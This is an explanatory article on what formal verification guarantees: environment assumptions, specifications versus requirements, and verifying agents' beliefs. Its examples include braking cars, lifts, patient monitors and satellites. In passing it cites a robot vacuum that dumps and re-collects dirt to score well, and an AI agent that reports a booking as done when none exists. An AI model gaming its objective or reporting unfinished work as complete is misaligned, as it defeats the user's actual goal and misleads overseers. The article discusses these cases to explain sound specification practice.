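# What a verification result guarantees: specifications of behaviour, specifications of the environment, and assumed operating conditions

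## What it means to verify a system

In computing and the engineering of computer-controlled machines, verifying a system means establishing that it meets its specification, a written statement of what it should do. Formal verification does this mathematically. An engineer writes both a description of the system and the specification in languages with exact meanings, then uses logic, usually with a computer's help, to show that every possible run of the described system meets the specification. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such methods on hardware and software.

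Verification produces a theorem, and like most theorems it has conditions. For a system that drives a car or detects missiles, many of these conditions concern the system's surroundings. A proof about the system cannot establish that the surroundings meet them, because that is an empirical question.

### Three inputs and an answer

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property to prove (Φ). The environment is everything that acts on the system or that the system acts on, including people and other machines.

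For a car that brakes by itself, S describes the braking program and the brakes. E describes how hard the car ahead may brake, how slippery the road may be and how the sensors respond. Φ might be the condition that the gap to the car ahead never falls below two metres. The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ under everything E permits, and "no" otherwise. Wing writes the same task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property and ⊨ means "satisfies".

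A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation. For the car, the run might begin with a wet road and a gap of ten metres, continue with the car ahead braking at full force, and end with a gap of one metre. Some tools provide a certificate with a "yes", which is a record of the proof. Many tools also report an error when they have only failed to find a proof, so a reported error does not always mean that something is wrong.

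People write all three inputs, and any of them may be wrong. An engineer who studies the counterexample may decide that the program brakes too late, that no real car can stop as abruptly as E allows, or that the two-metre requirement is too strict. Wing notes that the process can lead to changes in the environment model and the property as well as the system.

Engineers seldom know exactly what the environment will do, so they commonly let E permit any behaviour within stated limits. Such a model may include behaviour that never occurs in reality. A proof that covers this extra behaviour also covers what does occur, but verification can raise false alarms by reporting failures that only the extra behaviour would cause. Seshia and colleagues expect that verifying a car in rush-hour traffic this way would raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice.

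### Proof and testing

People usually gain confidence in a program by running it on examples. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made the much-quoted remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He explained why using a machine at his university that had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> pairs of such integers, and although one multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right.

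The remark has exceptions. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing a function on every possible input amounts to a proof, which is feasible when there are few enough inputs. When there are too many, a proof has to use the program's internal structure, showing for each step that if a certain condition held before it, another holds after it.

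Testing still has one advantage over proof, because a field test runs the real program on real hardware in its real surroundings, while a proof is about S and E, which are descriptions.

### Preconditions, and a search that goes wrong

Many programs work only if certain conditions hold before they start. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R to express this. It means that if the assertion P is true before program Q runs, then R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition.

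Binary search is the textbook case. The program looks for a target in a list sorted in ascending order. It compares the target with the middle item. If the middle item is smaller, the program discards that item and everything to its left. If the middle item is larger, it discards that item and everything to its right. It repeats this on the remaining items until it finds the target. If no items remain, it reports that the target is absent.

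The proof relies on the condition that if the target is in the list, it is in the part that remains. This is true at the start, when the program has discarded nothing. Every step preserves it because the precondition guarantees that the list is sorted, so everything to the left of an item that is too small is also too small.

If the program searches the unsorted list [3, 1, 2] for 3, it first checks the middle item, 1. Because 1 is smaller than 3, the program discards the 1 and everything before it, including the 3. Only 2 remains, so the program reports that 3 is absent. This answer is wrong even though the program has no error and the proof has no false step, because the proof covers only sorted lists. An unmet precondition removes the guarantee without making every answer wrong. Searches for 1 and 2 in the same list happen to succeed, so a few spot checks could easily miss the problem.

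When a program calls binary search, a verifier can check that the list is sorted, as the search requires. In an example from *Preconditions and postconditions*, a tutorial for the Java verifier JVerify, the tool accepts a call on {1, 3, 5} and rejects one on {4, 1, 5} because it cannot prove that the second list is sorted. The caller has to establish this precondition. But if the list comes from a file, a sensor or a person, no part of the proof establishes that it is sorted. The program can check, but checking a million items means looking at every one, while the search itself looks at about twenty. If nobody checks, the precondition becomes an assumption about the world.

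### The form of a verification theorem

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) states the general pattern for an agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Lowercase φ (phi) states the assumptions of the environment model E, and ψ (psi) corresponds to the property Φ. In binary search, φ is that the list is sorted, and ψ is that the answer is right.

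The assumptions usually cover the machine as well. Hoare noted that computers hold only a limited range of integers, and that designers may handle a sum beyond the limit in different ways: the program may halt, the result may stay at the largest number, or it may wrap round to zero. A proof that relies on one of these treatments may not hold on a machine that uses another. Dijkstra advised stating at the outset which properties of the arithmetic a proof needs.

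An "if–then" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part false. When φ fails, therefore, the theorem remains true and supports no conclusion about ψ in either direction. (Where φ can never hold, a proof goes through for any system whatever, and is empty.)

Russell and colleagues identify two ways in which a verified agent can still fail. One is that the assumption φ is false in the real world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a failure of this kind in a missile-warning system, although nobody had proved its software correct. On October 5, 1960, the American station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large number of incoming Soviet missiles because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers who assessed the threat disbelieved the warning, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that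 a proof would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers had not thought of the moon and so would have left it out of the formal description too.

The other way is that φ holds and the system satisfies ψ, but ψ is not what anyone wanted. Russell and colleagues take an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its container. It will empty the container onto the floor, clean up the same dirt and start again. This behaviour scores very well on dirt collected, and a verifier given that requirement would correctly answer "yes". The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor.

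The two can also combine, so that satisfying ψ does harm only because φ has failed. Suppose a heating controller must keep the heater on until the thermometer reads 20 degrees, on the assumption that the thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer sticks at 15, the controller keeps the heater on, as required, and the room overheats. If the requirement had been about the temperature of the room, the overheating would have violated it. It therefore matters whether ψ describes what the system does or what happens around it.

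### Verification and validation

Engineers use the word validation for checking that a requirement is the right one. Two glossary entries from the US standards agency, NIST's *Verification* and NIST's *validation*, define both terms as confirmation by objective evidence. Verification confirms that a system fulfils specified requirements, and validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 expressed the difference as two questions: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The standards also count tests and inspections as verification, but in formal methods, and from here on, the word means proof or exhaustive analysis. Validation then covers φ as well as ψ, since somebody has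 to check whether the assumptions in φ fit the place where the system will run.

The claim that a system is "verified" is therefore incomplete without the model of the system, the specification it was verified against, and the assumptions made. The *binary search* example published for OpenJML, another Java verifier, has a contract (a precondition and postcondition together) that requires the array to be sorted and to contain at least one element. "Binary search is verified" is too broad a summary of this example because the guarantee does not cover an empty array.

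The same contract also shows how easily ψ can be weaker than intended. Its clauses require the result to be a valid position in the array if the value is present, and −1 if it is not. They don't require the value to be *at* the position returned, so a program that returned 0 for every value present and −1 for every other value would satisfy them. JVerify's version of the postcondition includes the missing condition.

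A specification can be proved right only against another formal description, because a proof relates one exact description to another, and the wish in a person's head is not exact. If someone writes the wish down formally, a proof can relate the specification ψ to that text, but it can't show that the text matches the wish. Smith illustrates this with a program that should split a number into two factors. The specification asks for A and B such that A × B = C, and for C = 14 the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer then forbids the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. For this reason, Smith wanted computer scientists to speak of "relative consistency" between program and specification instead of "correctness".

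More recent work, prompted by AI systems that write both programs and specifications, supports his point. The *claimcheck* benchmark (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) pairs plain-English requests with formal contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 182 pairs the request and the contract disagree, and all 182 still pass verification. These mismatches were deliberate, so the count does not estimate how often such errors happen, but it does show that a verifier, which never receives the request, cannot catch them. Expert readers miss them too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. Reviewers had rated it "strong", even though an empty list always satisfies it.

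Lahiri concludes that only the user can say with authority whether a specification is correct. Tools can make the user's job easier, for instance by asking about cases where the request is ambiguous. In a small study of one such tool, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with it as without it. Amster and colleagues have one language model translate the contract back into English without access to the request, and a second model compare the two English texts. On the Dafny pairs, the average of the detection rates for matching and mismatched pairs was 93.1% with this method, against 84.0% for a single model given the request and the contract together. Both methods are forms of validation, and they provide evidence, but not proof, that ψ is right.

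The gap between ψ and what someone wanted but did not write down affects every kind of specification. The following sections mostly leave it aside and focus on φ, the assumptions on which a guarantee depends, and on whether ψ describes the system's own behaviour or the world that the behaviour is meant to affect.

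## Requirements on the environment and specifications of the machine

The heating controller with the stuck thermometer met a requirement about its own behaviour but would have failed one about the room's temperature. In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, based an account of requirements on this distinction. They separated what a customer wants to happen in the world from what a computer must do to bring it about, and examined what must be true of the world for the computer's behaviour to be enough.

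### Requirement, specification and given properties

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the computer with its software the "machine". People observe and judge the machine's effects in the environment, which for a lift controller includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment, and Zave writes that requirements concern nothing else. For example, the customer wants the lift to come to the floor where someone has pressed the button, and can say so without mentioning a computer.

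The machine and the environment affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. In the lift, these include switching on the motor and the state of the sensor at each floor. The position of the lift car is not shared, because the machine has no direct access to it. A specification, S, is a condition on shared phenomena alone. (Seshia and colleagues use S for the model of the system; in Jackson's notation it always means the specification.) To raise the car to a floor, S might require the machine to set the motor's direction to up, switch the motor on, wait until the sensor at that floor comes on, and switch the motor off.

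Nothing in this specification mentions where the car is. To get from S to R, Jackson adds given properties of the environment, E, which hold whatever the machine does. His list for the lift includes these:

- If the motor is on and its direction is up, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
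- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The machine then switches the motor off, and the car rises 8 more inches, so it stops 0.25 inches below the floor.

Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, where ⊢ means "entails". If a machine that satisfies S runs in an environment that has the properties in E, then R will be true. He insists that people must be able to deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An ordinary if–then statement, "if E and S are true, so is R", is weaker. Suppose someone leaves the 8 inches of coasting out of E. In a building where the car always coasts 8 inches, the if–then statement is still true, but only because of an unwritten fact. For Jackson, such a statement would be an assertion about the environment beyond those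 in E. Nobody could deduce from the shortened E where the car will stop, so requiring entailment reveals the omission.

The entailment does not show that the assumed coasting distance is correct. If a worn brake lets the car coast 12 inches, the car will stop 3.75 inches above the floor even though the machine satisfies S.

### Wishes, facts and control

R and S express wishes, while E states facts. Jackson calls the wishes optative and the facts indicative, after the grammatical moods. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which takes its definitions from a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, says that an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine.

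The mood of a sentence depends on what makes it true, and the wording alone may not show this. "The doors stay shut while the car is moving" is a given property if a mechanical catch holds the doors, and a requirement if the software has to hold them. An engineer who mistakes the requirement for a given property will not program the software to keep the doors shut. E must also describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. Jackson notes that this can be hard to predict, notoriously so for traffic patterns and human habits. If the prediction is wrong, E is false.

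It matters who controls each event, as well as whether the machine has access to it. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) use the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts a coin in the slot and pushes the barrier to a halfway position, after which the barrier keeps turning by itself and lets the visitor in. Visitors control the coins and pushes, and the machine controls the locking and unlocking of the barrier. The machine receives a signal for each coin and each push, but not when someone enters. Jackson and Zave hold that every event has exactly one controller. If both the machine and its environment can start the same kind of event, Jackson and Zave treat it as two kinds.

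The zoo's main requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, a specification may mention only shared events, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened. The requirement cannot serve as a specification because it mentions entries, which are not shared. The machine also cannot make anyone pay, so it has to prevent entries, which it can do only with the lock.

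Given properties of the turnstile link the requirement to the machine's specification. Pushes and entries alternate, so the number of entries can never exceed the number of pushes. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. The machine therefore only needs to count coins and pushes and, whenever the counts are equal, have the barrier locked before the next push. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before anyone can push again, so the specification gives the machine 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits for some of this time before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

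A programmer can meet the 760-millisecond deadline without knowing about the damping. If the zoo later installs a turnstile that allows pushes 400 milliseconds apart, a machine that locks after 700 milliseconds still satisfies its specification, but a second visitor can enter on the same coin.

Some requirements are impossible for any machine to meet in the given environment. The zoo also wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but a queue or a police cordon may stop them, so Jackson and Zave require only that the machine not prevent their entry. Jackson's lift customer might ask for the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Conventional lift equipment doesn't detect who pressed a button or who got out, so no program could do this. The customer would have to change the environment, perhaps by adding a way to identify passengers.

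### The patient monitor

In 2000, Zave and Jackson published *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter. Zave describes it as a condensed version of this work. The paper's running example is a hospital monitor. The requirement is that a nurse receives a warning if a patient's heart stops. The machine has a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station.

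Everything in the example is controlled by either the environment or the machine, and is either visible to the other side or hidden from it. The environment controls the heartbeat, which is hidden from the machine, and the sound from the chest, which the machine can pick up. The machine controls the buzzer, which people can hear, and its internal record of the sensor data, which they cannot see. The requirements R may refer to the heartbeat and the nurse, but the specification S may refer only to the chest sound and the buzzer. S requires the buzzer to sound if the chest sound stays below a certain threshold for a certain time.

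The argument from S to R has three steps. When the heart stops, the chest sound falls below the threshold. When the sound falls below the threshold, the buzzer sounds. When the buzzer sounds, a nurse hears it, because there is always a nurse near enough. Only the second step concerns the machine. The other two are assumptions about bodies and hospitals, which the authors call W, for "world" (Jackson's E). If either is false, the machine can meet its specification without bringing a nurse. The nurse may have gone to another ward, or a noisy pump beside the bed may keep the sound above the threshold, so that the buzzer stays silent.

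For the specification to be adequate, W and S together must imply R, written W ∧ S ⇒ R. The paper requires this implication to hold for every conceivable course of events, not just those that occur. That makes it as strict as Jackson's entailment, since a fact that happens to be true but is missing from W cannot make the implication hold. The paper also adds conditions to ensure that the descriptions do not contradict one another.

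This lets a buyer and a seller divide the work. The buyer is responsible for W and R, and for showing that W and S imply R. The seller is responsible for showing that the program, running on its hardware, satisfies S. If both succeed, the program on its hardware satisfies R in any world that fits W. The seller doesn't need to know cardiology, and the buyer doesn't need to read the program.

The division also helps assign fault after a failure. If the sound fell below the threshold and the buzzer stayed silent, the seller is at fault. If the buzzer sounded in an empty corridor, the fault lies with the hospital's staffing or with the buyer's assumption about it. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls such an assumption an expectation, because it prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, and he notes that it may call for written procedures for people to follow. This division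 suits a monitor made to order, but a manufacturer that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals has to write W itself, and each hospital has to find out whether W is true on its wards.

### A car on two roads

A car that brakes automatically illustrates the difference. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) when it detects a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The requirement is "no collision", and the behaviour specification is "brake fully within 0.5 seconds of detection". Suppose the machine uses the whole half-second, during which the car covers 10 metres.

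Once it starts braking, a car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 400/16 = 25 metres on a dry road, where full braking might give 8 m/s², and 400/8 = 50 metres on a slippery road, where it might give 4 m/s².

| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration under full braking | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Distance before braking starts | 10 m | 10 m |
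| Distance needed for braking | 25 m | 50 m |
| Total stopping distance | 35 m | 60 m |
| Result with an obstacle at 40 m | stops 5 m short | hits it at about 12.6 m/s |
| "Brake fully within 0.5 s of detection" | true | true |
| "No collision" | true | false |

The impact speed on the slippery road follows from the 30 metres left for braking. The square of the speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160, which gives an impact speed of about 12.6 metres per second. That is roughly 45 kilometres per hour, enough to kill a pedestrian. The machine behaves identically in both columns, so inspecting its program or its timing would not distinguish them.

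The specification alone therefore does not entail the requirement. The deduction needs a statement in E that full braking slows the car by at least about 6.7 m/s², the deceleration needed to stop from 20 m/s in 30 metres. It also needs the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle at detection. If the car detects the obstacle at 30 metres instead of 40, it crashes on the dry road too, at about 9 m/s, even though it again brakes within half a second of detection.

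*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines a published rule that is meant to guarantee a safe distance behind another car. The rule's figure for deceleration depends on the weather, the route and the car's maintenance. The force that stops a car depends on the friction between tyres and road, which is a property of both together. A downhill slope reduces the available braking, and so does a curve, because turning uses up some of the friction. Brakes weaken when they overheat or get wet, and tyres wear.

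When the deduction fails, as it does on the slippery road, changing the specification, the requirement or the stated properties of the environment, E, can restore it. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three kinds of change. A new specification could keep the car below 16 m/s. At that speed, it would cover 8 metres before braking and need 32 more to stop, even at 4 m/s². A revised requirement could say that any collision must happen at less than 13 m/s, which is true on both roads. A revised E could limit the claim to roads where full braking gives at least 6.7 m/s². Only the new specification makes the car drive differently. The other two changes alter what its maker claims, but leave the car as dangerous on the slippery road as before.

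### How the two kinds of specification compare

Checking a program against a behaviour specification requires modelling very little of the world. For the braking rule, a verifier needs the detection signal, the brake command, a clock, and a description of the program and the computer it runs on. Jackson makes this a condition on specifications. People must be able to show, without appealing to any property of the environment, that a machine can satisfy the specification.

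A requirement needs a model of everything between the machine and the result. The rule that Koopman and colleagues studied takes six quantities: the speeds of both cars, the response time, the hardest braking of the car in front, and the strongest acceleration and weakest guaranteed braking of the car behind. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration during the response time, it reduces to the sum in the table. The original derivation compared only the places where the two cars stop. If the car behind has much better brakes, the equations allow it to pass through the car in front during the manoeuvre and still stop behind it, so Koopman and colleagues added the condition that it stays behind at every moment.

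The two kinds also need different people to check them. A programmer can verify the braking rule by analysing the program, and can test it using a log of signals and commands. Dijkstra wanted computer scientists to limit themselves to the machine and its specification. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, quotes his view that a specification is a "firewall" between two problems. The pleasantness problem is whether a machine that meets the specification is the one people would like to have, and Dijkstra left it to psychology and experiment. The correctness problem is how to build a machine that meets the specification, and he assigned it to mathematics. Jackson replies that this narrow view has had lasting effects. Software developers say that they analyse the world, but most of their formal descriptions are of the machine.

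Checking a requirement takes people who know about roads, tyres or hospital wards, because most of the work is establishing E. A violation is easy to observe after the event, since any bystander can see a collision, but showing beforehand that none will occur is much harder. The machine's records are of limited help because they contain only what crossed the interface. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) applies this point to AI agents that act through other software. An agent that books transport may treat the job as done once the booking system has accepted its request, even though no booking exists. Park wants the agent to look for evidence of the result itself, such as a confirmation email.

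Users care about the requirement rather than the half-second between a signal and a command. The behaviour specification is useful as a step in an argument, and the same step can be used in several arguments. In the example, the braking rule gives "no collision" when combined with a dry road and "no collision above 13 m/s" when combined with a slippery one. A supplier can also promise to meet the behaviour specification without controlling the weather.

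If the system moves to another country or climate but the computer and its connections stay the same, a proof of the behaviour specification remains valid. However, the argument for the requirement has to start again from E, though much of E may carry over. Jackson distinguishes local problems, such as a bridge over one particular river, from ubiquitous ones, such as a car for use on roads everywhere. The bridge designer has to survey the riverbed, the currents and the local winds, while car designers rely on standard descriptions of roads instead of surveying each one. This saves a great deal of work, but perhaps nobody has compared the standard description with the hill where the car is now.

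### Where the machine ends

Engineers choose the boundary between machine and environment, which the comparison so far has taken as fixed. Jackson says that the terms are relative. For the developers of an operating system's core, for example, the environment includes the other programs on the same computer. Sensors are harder to classify, and his own examples place them on both sides of the boundary. In the lift example, the floor sensor's behaviour is one of the given properties in E, so the sensor is outside the machine. In the patient monitor example, the shared phenomenon is the sound from the chest, so the sensor that picks it up is inside the machine.

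The meaning of the braking rule depends on whether the detector belongs to the environment or the machine. If it belongs to the environment, the shared phenomenon is the detector's signal, and "brake fully within 0.5 seconds of detection" requires the machine to issue a braking command within 0.5 seconds of that signal. If the detector misses a child, the machine receives no signal, and the car can hit the child without violating the rule. If the detector belongs to the machine, the shared phenomenon is the light that reaches the camera, and the specification has to say which patterns of light require braking. A miss then violates the specification, but nobody knows how to write down exactly which images contain a child.

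Bennaceur and colleagues tested a case of this kind in a driving simulator. Their car combined a detector trained on photographs with a simple fixed rule for braking. In tests that compared adults with children, the detector consistently failed to recognise the children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The team then tried repairing each component separately. Further training the detector on 1,000 labelled images of child pedestrians cut collisions in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, with no change to the braking rule. In another experiment, they changed only the rule, so that the car began to brake gently at 30% confidence and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 2 in 25 runs. The results come from small numbers of simulated runs, but they show that whether the car meets the requirement depends on the detector and the rule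 together, wherever the engineers set the boundary between them.

Moving the boundary therefore changes who is responsible for the detector and how much a claim that the machine is "verified" covers, but it does not reduce what someone has to establish. If the detector is outside the machine, E must include the strong assumption that it signals every pedestrian in time, whereas if it is inside, the supplier has to prove this. US vehicle regulations, as published in the eCFR, define automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision and controls the brakes. Detection is part of the system under that definition, so a maker could not excuse a missed pedestrian by pointing out that the braking program never received a signal.

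Several writers give practical advice on where to set the boundary between the machine and its environment. Jackson allows engineers to count an extremely reliable device, such as an attached printer, as part of the machine. Jackson and Zave ignore the delay in the turnstile's wiring because it is negligible, but say that if it mattered they would treat the wiring as part of the environment and describe it there. Van Lamsweerde suggests counting sensors as part of the machine early in a project and narrowing the machine to the software later, when engineers assign responsibilities in more detail. On this advice, engineers can leave a device undescribed only when its faults are too rare or too small to affect the requirement.

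The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can go wrong when a device's behaviour is not described. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. Jackson explains that the light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. Operators who read it as the position were relying on an unstated given property, that the valve always responds to the current.

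*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) describes a system's input and output devices separately from its software and its environment. Its model uses four sets of variables. Monitored variables are quantities in the world that the system should measure, such as the distance to an obstacle, and controlled variables are quantities that it should influence, such as the speed of the car. Input variables are the values that the computer receives, and output variables are the values that it sends. The relation IN describes how sensors turn monitored quantities into inputs, SOF describes how the software turns inputs into outputs, and OUT describes how devices such as brakes turn outputs into effects. NAT describes the limits that nature imposes, and REQ is the requirement. The software is acceptable if IN, SOF, OUT and NAT together imply REQ.

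Engineers can then compare IN with the actual sensor and OUT with the actual brakes, separately from the program and the weather. The formula still doesn't constrain the software when a device breaks. Parnas and Madey point out that any software behaviour counts as acceptable when IN, OUT or NAT is false. They suggest writing additional versions for such cases, with a weaker IN that describes the faulty sensor and a weaker REQ that the software must still meet.

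## Verifying what an agent does given what it believes

To argue that a car will not collide, engineers need true statements about tyres, hills, fog and other drivers, but they know these things only in part. Russell and colleagues see this partial knowledge as the main difference between verifying AI systems and verifying traditional software, whose correctness engineers define for a fixed, known machine. They suggest that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids having to model the real environment.

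Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) develop this proposal in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* for systems in which one program makes the high-level decisions, such as whether to change lane, and conventional control systems do the steering. They call the decision program a rational agent and write it in a language in which programmers state its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of information, such as "thruster x is broken", and may be false.

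### From facts to beliefs

Engineers often write a safety requirement as □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not", so the formula reads "nothing bad ever happens". Checking it requires a model of the world in which bad things might happen. Dennis and colleagues replace this formula with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", so the new formula reads "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". To check this, a verifier only has to look at the program's store of beliefs. Similarly, ◇good ("something good eventually happens") becomes ◇B good.

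The team paraphrases the new safety formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is strictly a different formula, □¬B bad. The two differ when the agent has no belief either way. For example, a car with no information about the road ahead believes neither that there is an obstacle nor that the road is clear.

Neither formula could hold unconditionally for something a sensor can report, because the agent would believe in an obstacle as soon as a sensor reported one. Several of the properties the team proves therefore link a choice to a belief, for example that a car accelerates only when it believes doing so is safe.

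Their simplest example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried under a collapsed building. They begin by separating the decision program from the motors and sensors and listing everything that can pass between them. This robot's sensors can detect only whether a person is in its square.

Next they run a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. Whenever the robot requests perceptions, a test environment picks them at random. The model checker follows every possible choice, so the results hold for any sensor readings. They prove that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. They also prove that if it never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited all nine squares.

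They add assumptions about the world only after this. They assume that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is, and that the human stays still. From these assumptions and the second result, a theorem prover derives that the robot will find the human. The derivation fails without the assumption that the human stays still, because the human might crawl from an unsearched square into a searched one. In Jackson's terms, the assumptions belong to E and finding the human is the requirement R.

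Programmers have to repeat the model checking if they change the agent, but if they learn something new about the world, they change only the hypotheses. They can check each robot in a team separately and combine the results, adding the hypothesis that messages between the robots arrive.

### Satellites in formation

A larger case study concerns satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes as it passes overhead, so it has to deal with some faults without instructions. It has thrusters on the x, y and z axes, each with two fuel lines. If one line breaks, the agent can switch to the other.

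A component called the abstraction engine turns measurements into beliefs. The control system might record a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent needs only a belief about whether the thruster is broken. The team read this component's code to list the beliefs that might reach the agent from outside: that the satellite is close to a given position, that a thruster is broken, that a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and that a plan for reaching a position is available.

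The team also wrote down four hypotheses. "Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a plan, it eventually believes it has one. "Execution succeeds" means that whenever it carries out a plan, it eventually believes it has reached the position. "Switching succeeds" means that after it changes a fuel line, it eventually stops believing the thruster is broken. "No irreparable breaks" means that a broken thruster never makes the agent abort the manoeuvre. The table gives three of the results, with the number of states the model checker explored.

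| Thrusters that may break | Hypotheses | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Planning and execution succeed | It is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
| x, y and z | Planning succeeds | It is holding the position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| x only | Planning, execution and switching succeed; no irreparable breaks | It is holding the middle position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

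The last result covers only thruster x because including the other two made the verification take too long. The team used a dual-core laptop and a slow tool that executes the real program, so a modern machine would be faster. But each additional yes-or-no perception doubles the number of combinations that may arrive at any step, so ten perceptions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million.

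Model checking still found errors in software that the team had already tested in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. The agent's plans did not cover some situations, such as learning of a broken thruster after it had already aborted the manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster failing again. The programmers added plans for these cases.

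The conclusion of each result in the table is about what the agent believes. To conclude that the satellite really is in the middle position, we must also assume that it is there whenever the agent believes it is. Dennis and colleagues state this assumption but leave its proof to a separate analysis of the sensors. They also think it unlikely that anyone could guarantee the success of every plan. They would like future proofs to use probabilities, so that a theorem could assume that the sensors are right 98% of the time.

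### A car in fog

The argument for verifying beliefs is partly practical, because an agent chooses among a finite number of actions, while their effects in the world are usually infinite in number. The approach also makes assumptions easier to see. In a conventional model of a system and its surroundings, assumptions may be deep in the code, where users and even the modellers overlook them. In the search example, anyone who reads the theorem can see that it assumes the human stays still.

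This kind of verification also allows an agent to be compared with a human operator. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with adequate information will act to keep the aircraft safe, and does not examine the pilot's choices further. When an agent replaces the pilot, if engineers can specify what a good pilot would decide given the same information, a model checker can compare that decision with the agent's choice in every listed case.

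The approach still needs a model of the environment, because somebody has to decide which perceptions can arrive and when. Dennis and colleagues call their choices extremely conservative, and some are. Their study of cruise control even included the case where the car's sensors report that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. In the satellite study, however, perceptions could change only when the agent acted, although a real thruster can fail at any time, and in the last row of the table only one thruster could fail. These restrictions are also assumptions about the environment, though the team publishes the list of inputs for each result.

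The main objection is that an agent with false beliefs can satisfy the property and still cause harm. For the cruise-control agent, the team proved □(A accelerate → B safe), where A marks an action and B a belief. This means that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. The program also brakes when it loses the belief "safe".

Suppose that this car is travelling at 20 metres per second in fog, and that its sensors cannot detect a stationary car until it is 20 metres away. With the brakes and half-second delay of the earlier braking example, it needs 35 metres to stop on a dry road. Until the sensors detect the stationary car, the agent believes "safe", and its car keeps its speed or accelerates. The agent then drops the belief and brakes. Its car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 10 more while they do, and it hits the stationary car at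 about 15.5 metres per second, or 56 kilometres per hour.

Every choice in this run satisfies the property. The model checker explored the same sequence of perceptions, "safe" followed by its absence, and correctly accepted it, because the sequence doesn't record where the obstacle is. The missing assumption is that the car is safe whenever the agent believes it is. Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that something calculates "safe" correctly. In their tests, a simulator calculated it from the positions of the cars, so fog could not interfere.

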